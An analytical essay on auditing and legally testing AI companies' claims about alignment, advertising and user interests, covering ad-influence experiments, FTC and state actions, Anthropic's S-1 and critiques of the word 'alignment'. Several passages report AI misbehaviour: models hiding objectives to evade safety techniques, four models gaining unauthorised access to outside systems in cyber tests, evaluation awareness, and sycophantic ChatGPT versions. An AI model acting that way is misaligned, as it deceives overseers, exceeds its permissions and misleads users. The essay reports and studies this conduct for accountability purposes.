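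Answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question in the same product. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the product, the assistant called something "the best" in only one or two of its three answers. A screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser is therefore very weak evidence.

A company can also update a model between two measurements. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* reports that ChatGPT's citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4 starting on 1 December 2025, and that more of the activity it tracked had commercial intent. Seer Interactive attributes this to secret preparations for advertising. A routine update to ChatGPT's web search could have produced the same rise, and a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing the conditions over the same period in random order, as the coin toss does,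 largely solves this problem for advertisements that OpenAI can switch on and off, but it can't show whether OpenAI trained the model differently because of advertising.

Auditors also have to decide which of 18,000 answers recommend the brand, and they usually give that job to another model. If this grader makes random mistakes 5% of the time, in both directions, a 2-point difference shrinks to 1.8 and the number of answers needed rises to about 11,000 per condition. Mistakes that affect only one condition are much worse. If the grader can see the advertisement below the answer and mistakes it for a recommendation 3% of the time, the audit will show a false rise of about 2 points. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking experiment, changing only the grader moved the main result from 47% to 71%.

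The auditor should remove the advertisement before grading, hide which condition each answer came from, and have people check a random sample. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took a similar precaution. They agreed on the correct labels for a sample themselves, then tested their grader against those labels.

Software that detects promotional language would not require two conditions. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate advertisements hidden inside AI answers. The larger models stayed accurate when the advertising style changed, but the small ones that could run on a phone did not. The researchers knew of no public collection of real AI-written advertisements, so they used ones that other models had inserted. Such a detector also only identifies sales talk and can't show whether anyone paid for it.

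Auditors also cannot rely on ChatGPT's own account of its advertising. AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong* reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT answered incorrectly when someone asked it about their ads.

### Rerunning the "most aligned" test

Independent testers could check a claim like Anthropic's that Opus 5 is "most aligned" without seeing how the company trained the model. They would write their own scenarios, use another company's models as investigator and judge, and publish separate results for misuse, honesty and everyday advice. The claim would be well supported if Opus 5 came first under most reasonable weightings of those results. If it came first only under Anthropic's weighting, "most aligned" would largely reflect Anthropic's priorities.

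If scores typically vary by about 2 points from one session to the next, a difference of less than 0.1 between models could easily be chance, even with 3,200 sessions per model. Outsiders can already use Anthropic's Petri tool to run a version of this test on any model they can access. But they have no general right to test a model without its safeguards or to see the internal activity that may reveal evaluation awareness. Both kinds of access matter for evaluating a claim about how a model behaves when nobody is checking.

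### Following users after the conversation

To test OpenAI's claim that "Our goals are aligned with yours", somebody has to find out whether its users are better off. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 subscribers and find that 700 are better off for having used ChatGPT and 300 are not. If 95% of the first group renew and only 60% of the second, OpenAI's income follows its users' welfare fairly closely. If the figures are 93% and 91%, subscribers renew almost regardless of whether they benefit, and OpenAI's argument fails.

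Researchers could do much of this without OpenAI's permission. They might recruit 2,000 volunteers who don't subscribe and give a random half a $20-a-month plan for three months, which would cost $60,000. Comparing the two halves would show how much the plan helped people on average and which kinds of people it helped most. Afterward, the researchers could see whether the people it helped most were also the ones who went on to pay.

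Researchers should record facts where possible, such as whether a tenant got the deposit back or a student passed the exam. People's own ratings are less reliable because, as Cheng and colleagues found, flattery raises them. Regret is useful if measured after people learn something new. In the e-book experiments, for example, fewer people kept their book once they knew it was sponsored.

OpenAI's own evidence on advertising is the weaker kind. Its measures of consumer trust haven't changed, and it reported in March that few people dismissed advertisements. Both results are reassuring if users can tell when an advertiser has influenced an answer, but the e-book experiments suggest that they mostly can't. In that case, trust would stay high whether or not advertisers influenced answers.

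### Getting evidence from inside the company

Outsiders can't answer questions about training rewards or launch decisions from accounts they create themselves. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes the reliance on outside testing to legal limits and platforms' lack of cooperation. Researchers have four main ways to learn more.

Hired auditors can ask for almost anything, including source code, training records and interviews with staff. But the company pays and usually chooses them, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A lazy auditor might only compare the company's written policy with its managers' assurances. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems like these keep changing, and that auditors have to observe what they do.

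Embedded evaluators would work inside the company on behalf of an outside body and watch decisions as they happen. An evaluator at OpenAI could have recorded expert testers' unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its launch, whereas OpenAI disclosed that unease only after the launch had gone wrong. Evaluators would also see the launches that never become scandals, which outsiders need to know about to judge a promise about what a company generally does. Evaluators need the right to publish without the company's approval. However, a company can end the arrangement, and people who share an office for a year tend to become sympathetic to each other.

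Users can also donate their chat logs. Researchers can then study what happened to real people and ask them a month later how things turned out, which is a good way to test OpenAI's claim about shared goals. But the donors won't be typical. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their questions from two public collections of real chats and warn that both over-represent people interested in technology. Chat logs also don't show why a model answered as it did.

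European law provides the fourth route. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a first for an AI chatbot. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the European Union, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) describes the regime as the Act's most demanding. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, so outsiders don't yet know how well this route works.

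Three of its duties are relevant to the claims. OpenAI must pay for an independent audit every year, keep a public library of its advertisements, and give approved researchers access to internal data for studying "systemic risks" in the European Union. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues include threats to online shoppers among these risks, so a study of whether advertising distorts ChatGPT's shopping advice should have a good chance of approval. The library could also help by showing researchers when a brand's campaign started and stopped.

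The Act's yearly audit covers a company's legal duties, but no article requires a company's goals to match its customers'. The Act also defines advertising narrowly, as content that someone pays the platform to promote. Solarova and colleagues ran three pairs of simulated TikTok accounts for ten days, pairing an adult with a minor who had the same interests. TikTok followed the law by not targeting the minors with formal advertisements, but it showed them undisclosed promotions by influencers and brands that closely matched their interests. The law doesn't count these promotions as advertisements. The sample was small, but the same definition could also miss ChatGPT answers that favoured a company that had paid OpenAI for something other than promotion.

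### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons not to share everything with outsiders. People tell assistants about illnesses, affairs and debts, and deleting names doesn't always hide who they are. Users who donate their conversations can't consent for the other people they mention. OpenAI has also told users that their conversations stay private, and giving a university millions of those conversations would break that promise.

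Researchers could test whether advertising affects which brands ChatGPT recommends without reading anyone's chats. OpenAI could randomly make 1% of eligible conversations ineligible for advertisements before ChatGPT starts to answer. Researchers would write a program to count how often ChatGPT recommends each brand in the two groups, and OpenAI would run it on its own computers while an auditor watched, then share only the totals. If ten million eligible conversations a day involved shopping, the 1% would supply 100,000 answers daily, far more than outsiders could easily collect. The auditor would still have to check the program's accuracy on a sample, perhaps using invented conversations.

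The security objection is strongest for details that would help someone manipulate the system. A full description of how OpenAI selects advertisements, for example, would help fraudsters. Published test scenarios can also end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it was trained on them. An independent body could keep a secret set of scenarios and run them on each new model through ordinary access. The company wouldn't see the scenarios in advance, and the testers wouldn't need a copy of the model. The testers would have to replace the scenarios regularly, because a company can record what its model receives.

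Trade secrets are a more convenient objection, because a company can call almost any embarrassing record commercially sensitive. The Digital Services Act lets a company ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. In return, the company must propose another way of providing the data or suitable alternative data. This seems a sensible rule for voluntary audits too.

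To check the promise about time spent, for example, an auditor could examine OpenAI's product experiments in confidence and publish only two numbers: how many of the tested changes kept people using the product longer while helping them less, and how many of those changes OpenAI launched. Competitors would learn almost nothing from this. The auditor would have to take the list of experiments from the system that runs them, since a list compiled by managers might leave out the embarrassing ones.

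## When can the law hold a company to the word?

Regulators and courts can demand internal messages and records of launch decisions and training rewards that outside researchers can't get. But a case about a misleading claim can succeed only if the claim is definite enough to be false. American law excuses "puffery", sales talk too vague to count as a factual claim, and companies often use "aligned" that vaguely.

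### Puffery and evidence

*Types of Claims*, a legal text on American advertising, describes two kinds of puffery. One is a boast that no reasonable buyer would rely on, such as a café's promise of the best coffee in the universe. The other is a claim of superiority so general that people take it as an opinion. A guide from the American advertisers' trade body, ANA (2024), says that puffery needs no evidence, but that words that are puffery in one context can be an objective claim in another.

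*NAD Holds Puffery Analysis Depends on Material Connection Disclosure* (2025) describes advertisements in which Dr Katz held up a bottle of TheraBreath and said, "It's a better mouthwash. I guarantee it." The National Advertising Division, the industry's self-regulator, held that whether this was puffery depended partly on whether the advertisements made clear that Katz had founded the brand. People expect founders to boast, but they may take the same words from an independent dentist as professional advice. OpenAI wrote "Our goals are aligned with yours" on its own website, where readers expect some boasting.

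Objective claims are different because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for them in advance. According to the law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), these claims generally concern something measurable or verifiable, and a reasonable basis means the evidence experts in the field would consider adequate. Venable is writing about products such as foods and cosmetics, but the FTC applies the same principle to software.

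Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, an advertisement that implies a certain kind of support, such as a laboratory test, must have it. Otherwise the agency weighs the benefits and drawbacks of requiring evidence, including how much harm a false claim would do and how expensive a proper test would be.

A company can therefore break the rule even with a true claim, if it had no good evidence when it made the claim. The FTC can ask OpenAI for its evidence, so the agency doesn't have to run an 18,000-answer experiment on ChatGPT. Consumers, however, can't sue under the FTC Act, and under state laws such as California's they generally have to prove that a claim was false or misleading, rather than merely unsupported.

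### Four statements

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the four statements below, so what follows is analysis.

OpenAI's statement "Our goals are aligned with yours" is probably puffery, because it doesn't specify which goals match or how closely. A regulator could still argue that the surrounding text makes it more definite, since OpenAI explains there how it earns money and judges success. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement makes on a reasonable member of its audience, and someone in distress who is deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT might rely on the statement more than most people would. Even then, the case would probably depend on the more specific promises around the statement.

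"Most aligned model" is harder to classify. On its own, it resembles the vague claims of superiority that the law treats as opinion. Anthropic's full sentence about Claude Opus 5 added "to date on our automated behavioral audit", which makes it a claim about test results. Anthropic has those results, so the longer version is easier to test and to defend. Anthropic would be responsible for the shorter version if it used it in an advertisement, while a newspaper that shortens the sentence is responsible for its own headline.

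Customers may also read more into the claim than Anthropic wrote. Suppose 300 people in a survey see an advertisement with the words "our most aligned model", and 34% take it to mean that the model serves its users better than earlier ones did. If 14% of another 300 people think so after seeing the advertisement without those words, the phrase would account for the difference of 20 percentage points. In disputes between competitors, US courts have often accepted around 15% as evidence that an advertisement conveys a message. Anthropic would then need evidence that the model does serve its users better, and the published results on how Opus 5 treats ordinary users were mixed.

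"Ads do not influence answers" is the most clearly factual of the four, because it has no qualifications and an experiment could disprove it. OpenAI can cite its separate systems for answers and advertisements as evidence, but experts would probably also want a paired test comparing answers with and without advertisements. The FTC's factors favour requiring this test, because OpenAI could run it cheaply and a false promise could affect hundreds of millions of people. "Influence" is also broad enough to cover training, which neither kind of evidence would address.

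"We do not optimise for time spent" is specific enough to test, but only with records from inside the company. OpenAI could defend it by arguing about what counts as optimising. Even if the promise is literally true, the FTC can treat it as deceptive if it gives a false overall impression. A reader might reasonably take it to mean that OpenAI doesn't design ChatGPT to keep people coming back, although the company has had a target for daily users. OpenAI would reply that it disclosed in its August 2025 post that it tracks return visits. That is a good answer for that post, but not for the January 2026 promise, which doesn't mention return visits.

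### The FTC's cases about AI claims

In September 2024, the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, and it has brought others since. These five settlements turned on what companies had told customers:

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 and notices to past subscribers |
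| Evolv | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | It overstated how well they did both | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision | Its face recognition had no gender or racial bias | It lacked the evidence | No such claims without reliable testing |
| accessiBe | Its AI could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | It could not | $1 million |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was about 53% | No accuracy claims without evidence |

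The phrase "robot lawyer" could pass for a joke, but DoNotPay gave it a testable meaning by telling people that its product could do particular legal jobs. IntelliVision's claim that its facial recognition software was "unbiased" is an even closer parallel to "aligned". The word can be just as vague, but a test can show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. If a company defined alignment that precisely, the FTC could treat its claim the same way.

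These companies settled, so no trial determined where puffery ends. The payments were also small, partly because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can impose an order, and breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

The agency's policy has also changed. In December 2025, the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. That case concerned what customers could do with the tool, not what Rytr said about it, so cancelling the order didn't weaken the rule about evidence.

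The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots is a study, so the agency has not accused anyone of breaking the law as part of it. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, what they tell users about the risks, and how they make money from engagement. The last question concerns incentive alignment, though the FTC didn't use the term.

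A more serious FTC investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). With these documents, it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

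On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) also reports that people at other AI companies received demands, though the agency didn't name them. Subpoenas and testimony help the FTC decide whether to sue, but they don't show that anyone broke the law.

### What the states are alleging

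American states have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges the marketing of ChatGPT as "Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe". It quotes Altman comparing GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and objects that advertisements about farming and car repair don't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

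OpenAI could plausibly call the line about experts puffery. The objection to the farming advertisements is harder to dismiss because they show the product doing particular jobs. But Florida's evidence that the product is unreliable is less specific. One study it cites found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, which is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT diagnoses a crop disease.

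According to the Miami Herald, Florida also argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to increase engagement and subscription revenue. If Florida can prove this, it will have shown a conflict between OpenAI's incentives and its users' interests without having to define "aligned".

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and will keep improving its safeguards. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits came after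 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $10,000 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counts violations. A misleading advertisement seen by 100,000 people would bring a penalty of $10,000 if the court counted the advertisement as one violation, or $1 billion if it counted each person who saw it.

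A coalition of 42 states is also investigating OpenAI. The coalition's 12 June subpoena covered advertising, engagement and sycophancy, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The subpoenaed records could show whether OpenAI kept its promise about time spent.

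None of these actions appears to have depended on the word "aligned". Florida cites an OpenAI page called *How we think about safety and alignment*, but quotes a sentence from it about safety. This makes sense for a prosecutor, because jurors know what it means for a product to be unsafe, and OpenAI has used "safe" and "reliable" to far more customers than it has used "aligned". A company that described its product only as "aligned" would be harder to sue for what it said, though not for harm the product caused.

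### Britain and the European Union

British and European law would apply similar tests. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false or deceptive claims that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, but allows obvious exaggeration that people don't take literally. Courts and authorities can ask a company for evidence of a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them without going to court first and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Britain's advertising code also requires companies to hold evidence for an objective claim before they publish it.

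Both systems also cover misleading omissions, which means leaving out information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. OpenAI could fall under these rules if it repeated its promise about time spent without mentioning its targets for daily users. The European Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, so the rules can protect people on ChatGPT's free plan. EU law also bans search results that hide paid placement, so secretly sponsored answers would be risky for OpenAI even if it had never promised answer independence.

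### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed the Form S-1 for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The company amended the form at least three times, most recently in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before it took effect on 18 November.

Investors have stronger rights over a company's registration statement than consumers have over an advertisement. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an important falsehood or left out something needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and most don't have to show that they read the document.

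Share buyers can also claim much larger sums than subscribers. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. If a false statement caused the shares to fall by 10%, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion. A subscriber misled into paying $20 a month for a year has lost at most $240.

The comparison below is between Anthropic's public wording and its S-1. The passages on alignment come from *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), and the description of Anthropic's revenue comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The duty to balance different interests is on the filing's cover.

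| Subject | Wording for customers and the public | Wording for investors |
|---|---|---|
| How aligned the models are | Opus 5 is "our most aligned model to date" on its audit | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Reliability | Claude is "designed to be reliable, accurate, and collaborative" | Its models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives |
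| Whose interests count | Claude should "act unambiguously in our users' interests" | The company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects and its public mission |
| Advertising | "Claude will remain ad-free" | Revenue comes from metered use and subscriptions, with no advertising product |

Both statements in each pair can be true. Opus 5 can have the best score so far while the scores become harder to trust, and Claude can serve a user within limits set by a company that also has stockholders. Anthropic has warned the public about some of these problems in its system cards and August risk report, which discuss models that recognise tests. But someone who installs the app will probably see the word "reliable" and not the warnings. The advertising row also shows that investors aren't always told more than customers, since Anthropic gives customers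 a promise and gives investors a description of how it earns money now.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that customers can reduce their use fairly quickly. An AI company can cite users' freedom to leave as a reason to trust that its incentives are aligned with theirs, but that freedom is a risk for investors, especially because Anthropic has to make some payments for computing power regardless of demand.

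Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which could weaken the case for flat fees. That case depends on extra answers costing the company money, and an extra answer costs much less if it uses computers that Anthropic has already paid for and would otherwise leave idle. For now, the company is short of computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity it books years ahead. But if demand falls short of its commitments, keeping customers talking will become more attractive.

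### Candour or legal caution?

Mills calls the S-1 "an unusually candid warning". In it, Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and admits that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Anthropic amended the filing a week later to add a specific warning, and standard legal wording rarely changes that fast. According to Rijo, the new warning was that AI might "imminently" speed up the company's progress enough to meet a definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out when it needs stronger safeguards.

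A sceptic would say that a company going public has good legal reasons to list every danger it can think of. A specific warning can protect it if an optimistic forecast turns out wrong, and the law that shields many companies' forecasts from investors' lawsuits doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic could hardly have left out its own staff's fears, either. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over the risks of AI and that the company's head of alignment science agreed with him. If the S-1 hadn't mentioned those fears, an investor who lost money could have pointed to that exchange.

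A long discussion of risk isn't necessarily candid. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, as one would expect of a document written for people buying shares. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety. On his reading, it treats most alignment problems as ordinary business issues and mentions existential risk only briefly.

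Each reading is partly right, but about a different part of the document. A company risks little by warning that something "may" happen, and the warning protects it in court. An account of something that has already happened is better evidence, because it can embarrass the company and investors can check it. Legal pressure plays a part in those accounts too, since courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had come true. The disclosure about the four models is therefore better evidence than the sentence about measuring alignment.

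The S-1 could also become evidence in a consumer case. If Anthropic now advertised that it had verified that Claude always acts in its users' interests, a regulator could ask what reasonable basis it had for the claim and cite the company's own warning in the S-1 that its ability to measure alignment may decline.

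## Does the marketing change what people think alignment is?

Marketing that a court would excuse as puffery could still mislead people about what alignment research is. Someone who knows the word only from product announcements might think it means that customers are happy with an assistant. But users in OpenAI's A/B test of a GPT-4o update liked a flattering model that was breaking the company's own rules. Others might take alignment to mean good manners, although Anthropic found its "most aligned" model slightly more condescending than the others in the comparison. People may also think alignment is a finished feature, when no developer can yet show that a model will pursue the intended goals once nobody is checking. This last mistake probably matters most, because voters who believe companies have solved the problem have little reason to want more research or regulation.

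### The argument from two meanings

LaCroix and colleagues argue that AI companies and researchers benefit from words that mean one thing to the public and another to specialists. Applied to alignment, the argument has four steps:

1. In public and policy discussion, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values.
2. In technical work, it usually refers to something much narrower, such as a score from a reward model.
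3. A company that uses the word benefits from the first meaning, because its product sounds ethically sound.
4. If someone objects, the company can fall back on the second meaning and reply that it was only talking about the score.

They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". It is a form of strategic polysemy, which means using a word with several meanings so that different audiences hear different claims. Politicians do something similar when they hint. When George W. Bush cited the Dred Scott case as an example of a bad Supreme Court decision, some listeners took this to mean he was willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned, though he hadn't mentioned abortion.

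Bush presumably knew what he was doing. LaCroix and colleagues first describe strategic polysemy as intentional, but then say that nobody has to mean to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it. For example, an engineer might sincerely use "aligned" for a test result, a marketing team might put the word in a headline because it sounds good, and a journalist might drop the qualification to save space. Customers could then believe something false though nobody had lied to them.

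This is a realistic picture of how a large company works. But if intent doesn't matter, the charge depends entirely on whether audiences predictably misunderstand the word, and company documents can't establish that.

### Which steps have evidence behind them?

| Step | What LaCroix and colleagues offer | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The word suggests moral harmony | Other writing about AI and values | Asking people what they take it to mean |
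| Its technical use is narrow | Analysis of technical texts | More of the same |
| Companies benefit from the first meaning | An account of incentives in business, research and the media | An experiment on trust or sales |
| Companies can retreat to the second | The fact that both meanings are available | Cases in which a company did so |

The second step is well supported, because anyone can read how developers train and score their models. To support the third, LaCroix and colleagues cite Tully, Longoni and Appel, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. Tully and her colleagues also suggest that companies might benefit from marketing to such people. That gives companies a motive to keep AI mysterious, but it doesn't show that any particular word has that effect.

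On the fourth step, LaCroix and colleagues give no example of a company that retreated when challenged over "alignment". Their example for "reasoning" is better. The title of a well-known paper says that a prompting method "elicits reasoning" in language models, but the text leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning.

The argument fits "our most aligned model" well but fits OpenAI's "Our goals are aligned with yours" badly. Anthropic can fall back on a narrow meaning of "most aligned", the average score on its audit. OpenAI's sentence is about a company's goals, which no reward model or test score defines. If challenged, OpenAI could explain its business model or admit to speaking loosely, but it couldn't fall back on a technical definition.

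### Is this just how words work?

LaCroix and colleagues accept that many words have a technical sense that differs from the everyday one. They call ordinary flexibility of meaning "innocent polysemy" and agree that sciences often take everyday words and make them more exact. They object when people in a field keep using a word they know will mislead the public, even though plainer alternatives exist. Doctors aren't accused of manipulation for calling a test result "positive" when it is bad news, as it often is. They don't profit when a patient misunderstands the word, and they usually correct the mistake at once.

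Companies can also point out that they publish definitions. Anthropic's system cards explain what its audit measures, and the company named the audit in the same sentence as its boast about Opus 5. LaCroix and colleagues reply that footnotes and disclaimers don't remove responsibility for a misleading term. Their view seems too strict when readers see the qualification alongside the claim, but about right when it appears on page 90 of a technical report.

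The best reply is that businesspeople talked about aligned incentives and aligned teams long before AI companies used the word. A reader who sees "Our goals are aligned with yours" may take it to mean that the company does well when its customers do, which is roughly what OpenAI went on to argue. That reader might be too trusting about OpenAI's finances without having learned anything false about alignment research.

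In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He suggested using a name like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understood anything. A company that replaced "alignment" with G0034 in its marketing would have to explain what "our highest G0034 to date" meant.

LaCroix and colleagues propose replacing "alignment" with a description of how closely a model's outputs match "developer or user preferences". That is clearer, but the "or" hides cases where the two conflict, as when a shop wants to make a sale and a customer wants a cheap kettle. LaCroix and colleagues also suggest that misalignment could often be called a software bug or a design defect. "Bug" has the advantage of sounding less moral, but it suggests that an engineer can find and fix a faulty line of code, and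 a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere may not have one.

### Researchers don't agree on the meaning either

If marketing has distorted the word "alignment", the word should have had an earlier meaning. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find at least three ideals that researchers pursue under this name. Some want models to reliably do what people ask. Others want to keep AI from creating or worsening harmful social trends, such as discrimination or addiction, in the settings where people use it. A third group wants to prevent future systems from pursuing harmful goals and taking control away from humans.

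According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on the last of these, and other academics and companies then adopted it. They quote OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which said that language models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful and concluded that "these models are not aligned with their users". So a customer who thinks alignment means a helpful and pleasant assistant is fairly close to a sense that OpenAI's researchers used before ChatGPT existed, though marketing may have spread that meaning.

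The ideals can also conflict. A model that makes up fewer facts is more useful to customers and spreads less misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that researchers worried about an AI takeover may object to such an improvement without specific safeguards, because a more competent model may also be better at deceiving its overseers. So a new model could be "more aligned" by one group's standard and less aligned by another's.

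This matters to lawmakers as well as customers. The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent and requires appropriate methods for evaluating models. Jha and colleagues complain that it doesn't distinguish between these ideals. An audit for racial bias and an audit for whether a model can copy itself to another computer need different methods, and an official who asked only for an "alignment audit" might get the wrong one.

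### Whose values?

LaCroix and colleagues think "alignment" sounds too ethical for what it describes. Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the word makes an ethical choice look like an engineering task.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, often as choices between two answers, and gave little attention to whose values a system should follow.

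The finding about definitions is striking because the team had discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. The finding about preferences is less surprising, because the team started from four influential papers that had all helped establish training on human feedback, then collected others that cited them. A sample built around research on preventing an AI takeover, for example, might have looked different.

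Bristow and colleagues add that "misalignment" can be a euphemism. If someone loses a job because of biased software, calling this a misalignment makes it sound like a minor mechanical fault. They also point out that disadvantaged people can learn to expect less than they deserve. A tenant who has only had bad landlords may give a high rating to advice that tells her to put up with the damp. A model trained on that rating would match her preference but still serve her badly.

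Researchers can reasonably defend definitions like Christiano's, which leave the choice of goals open, by arguing that someone who designs brakes doesn't have to decide where people should drive. This defence works for a research programme whose readers know what the definition leaves out. It works less well once a company tells millions of people with different interests that its model is "aligned", because they have no way of knowing that the choice of whose goals to follow was left for later. Both complaints can be right, since a word can sound moral and still conceal whose morals it refers to.

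### Claude in the European Parliament's archives

A public institution has relied on language of this kind, though its documents used the word "constitutional" where a researcher might have written "aligned". In October 2024, Anthropic announced that the European Parliament was using Claude in Archibot, a tool that answers questions about more than two million official documents dating back to 1952. *An AI tool is making the European Parliament's history easier to understand* (Davies, 2024) reported the launch. Anthropic's customer story, *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, lists "Constitutional AI", the company's name for training a model with a written set of principles, among Archibot's key features and credits it with "ensuring trustworthy and controlled use of AI technology".

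Smart and colleagues write that the Parliament based its choice on Anthropic's claim that constitutional AI is value-aligned. The Parliament's documents support a weaker conclusion. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained some of them through an access request and quotes them in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). The archives unit states that the constitutional approach "ensures" that answers respect the values of the United Nations' Declaration of Human Rights. It also writes that the Claude models "are specifically trained to respect privacy" and presents the constitutional approach as a way of reducing risk.

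In these passages, officials treat a training method as a guarantee, though a model can break the principles it was trained on. ICCL also asks why the unit checked the model against Anthropic's approach rather than the EU's data protection law and AI Act.

But the passages don't show that the Parliament chose Claude because of the constitution, and there were more practical reasons for the choice. The Parliament got access to Claude through an existing contract between the European Commission and Amazon, and it has no contract with Anthropic. According to ICCL, the Parliament was locked into Amazon's cloud, and the only two models with documented tests were Claude and Amazon's Titan. The test was 30 questions in French. Claude gave an early European president's name as "Robert Schuman 7", which ICCL thinks is the address of a café in Brussels, and Titan did no better.

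Davies quotes Ludovic Delépine, the head of the archives unit, who had different priorities. He wanted the Parliament to stay in control of whatever it built, and he didn't want anyone to collect or extract its data for other purposes. According to ICCL, he made the remark about control in a promotional video for Anthropic.

The technical description in a later article by Delépine (2025), *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, is mostly about search. The system finds the 30 passages that best match a question, ranks them again, keeps at most eight, and has the model write an answer from those. Delépine mentions that the model "is constitutional AI" in the same sentence as a setting that reduces randomness, as if both were technical specifications. The claim about the constitution therefore helped the Parliament justify using Claude, and may have helped it choose Claude, but these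 documents don't show that it would have chosen something else without that claim.

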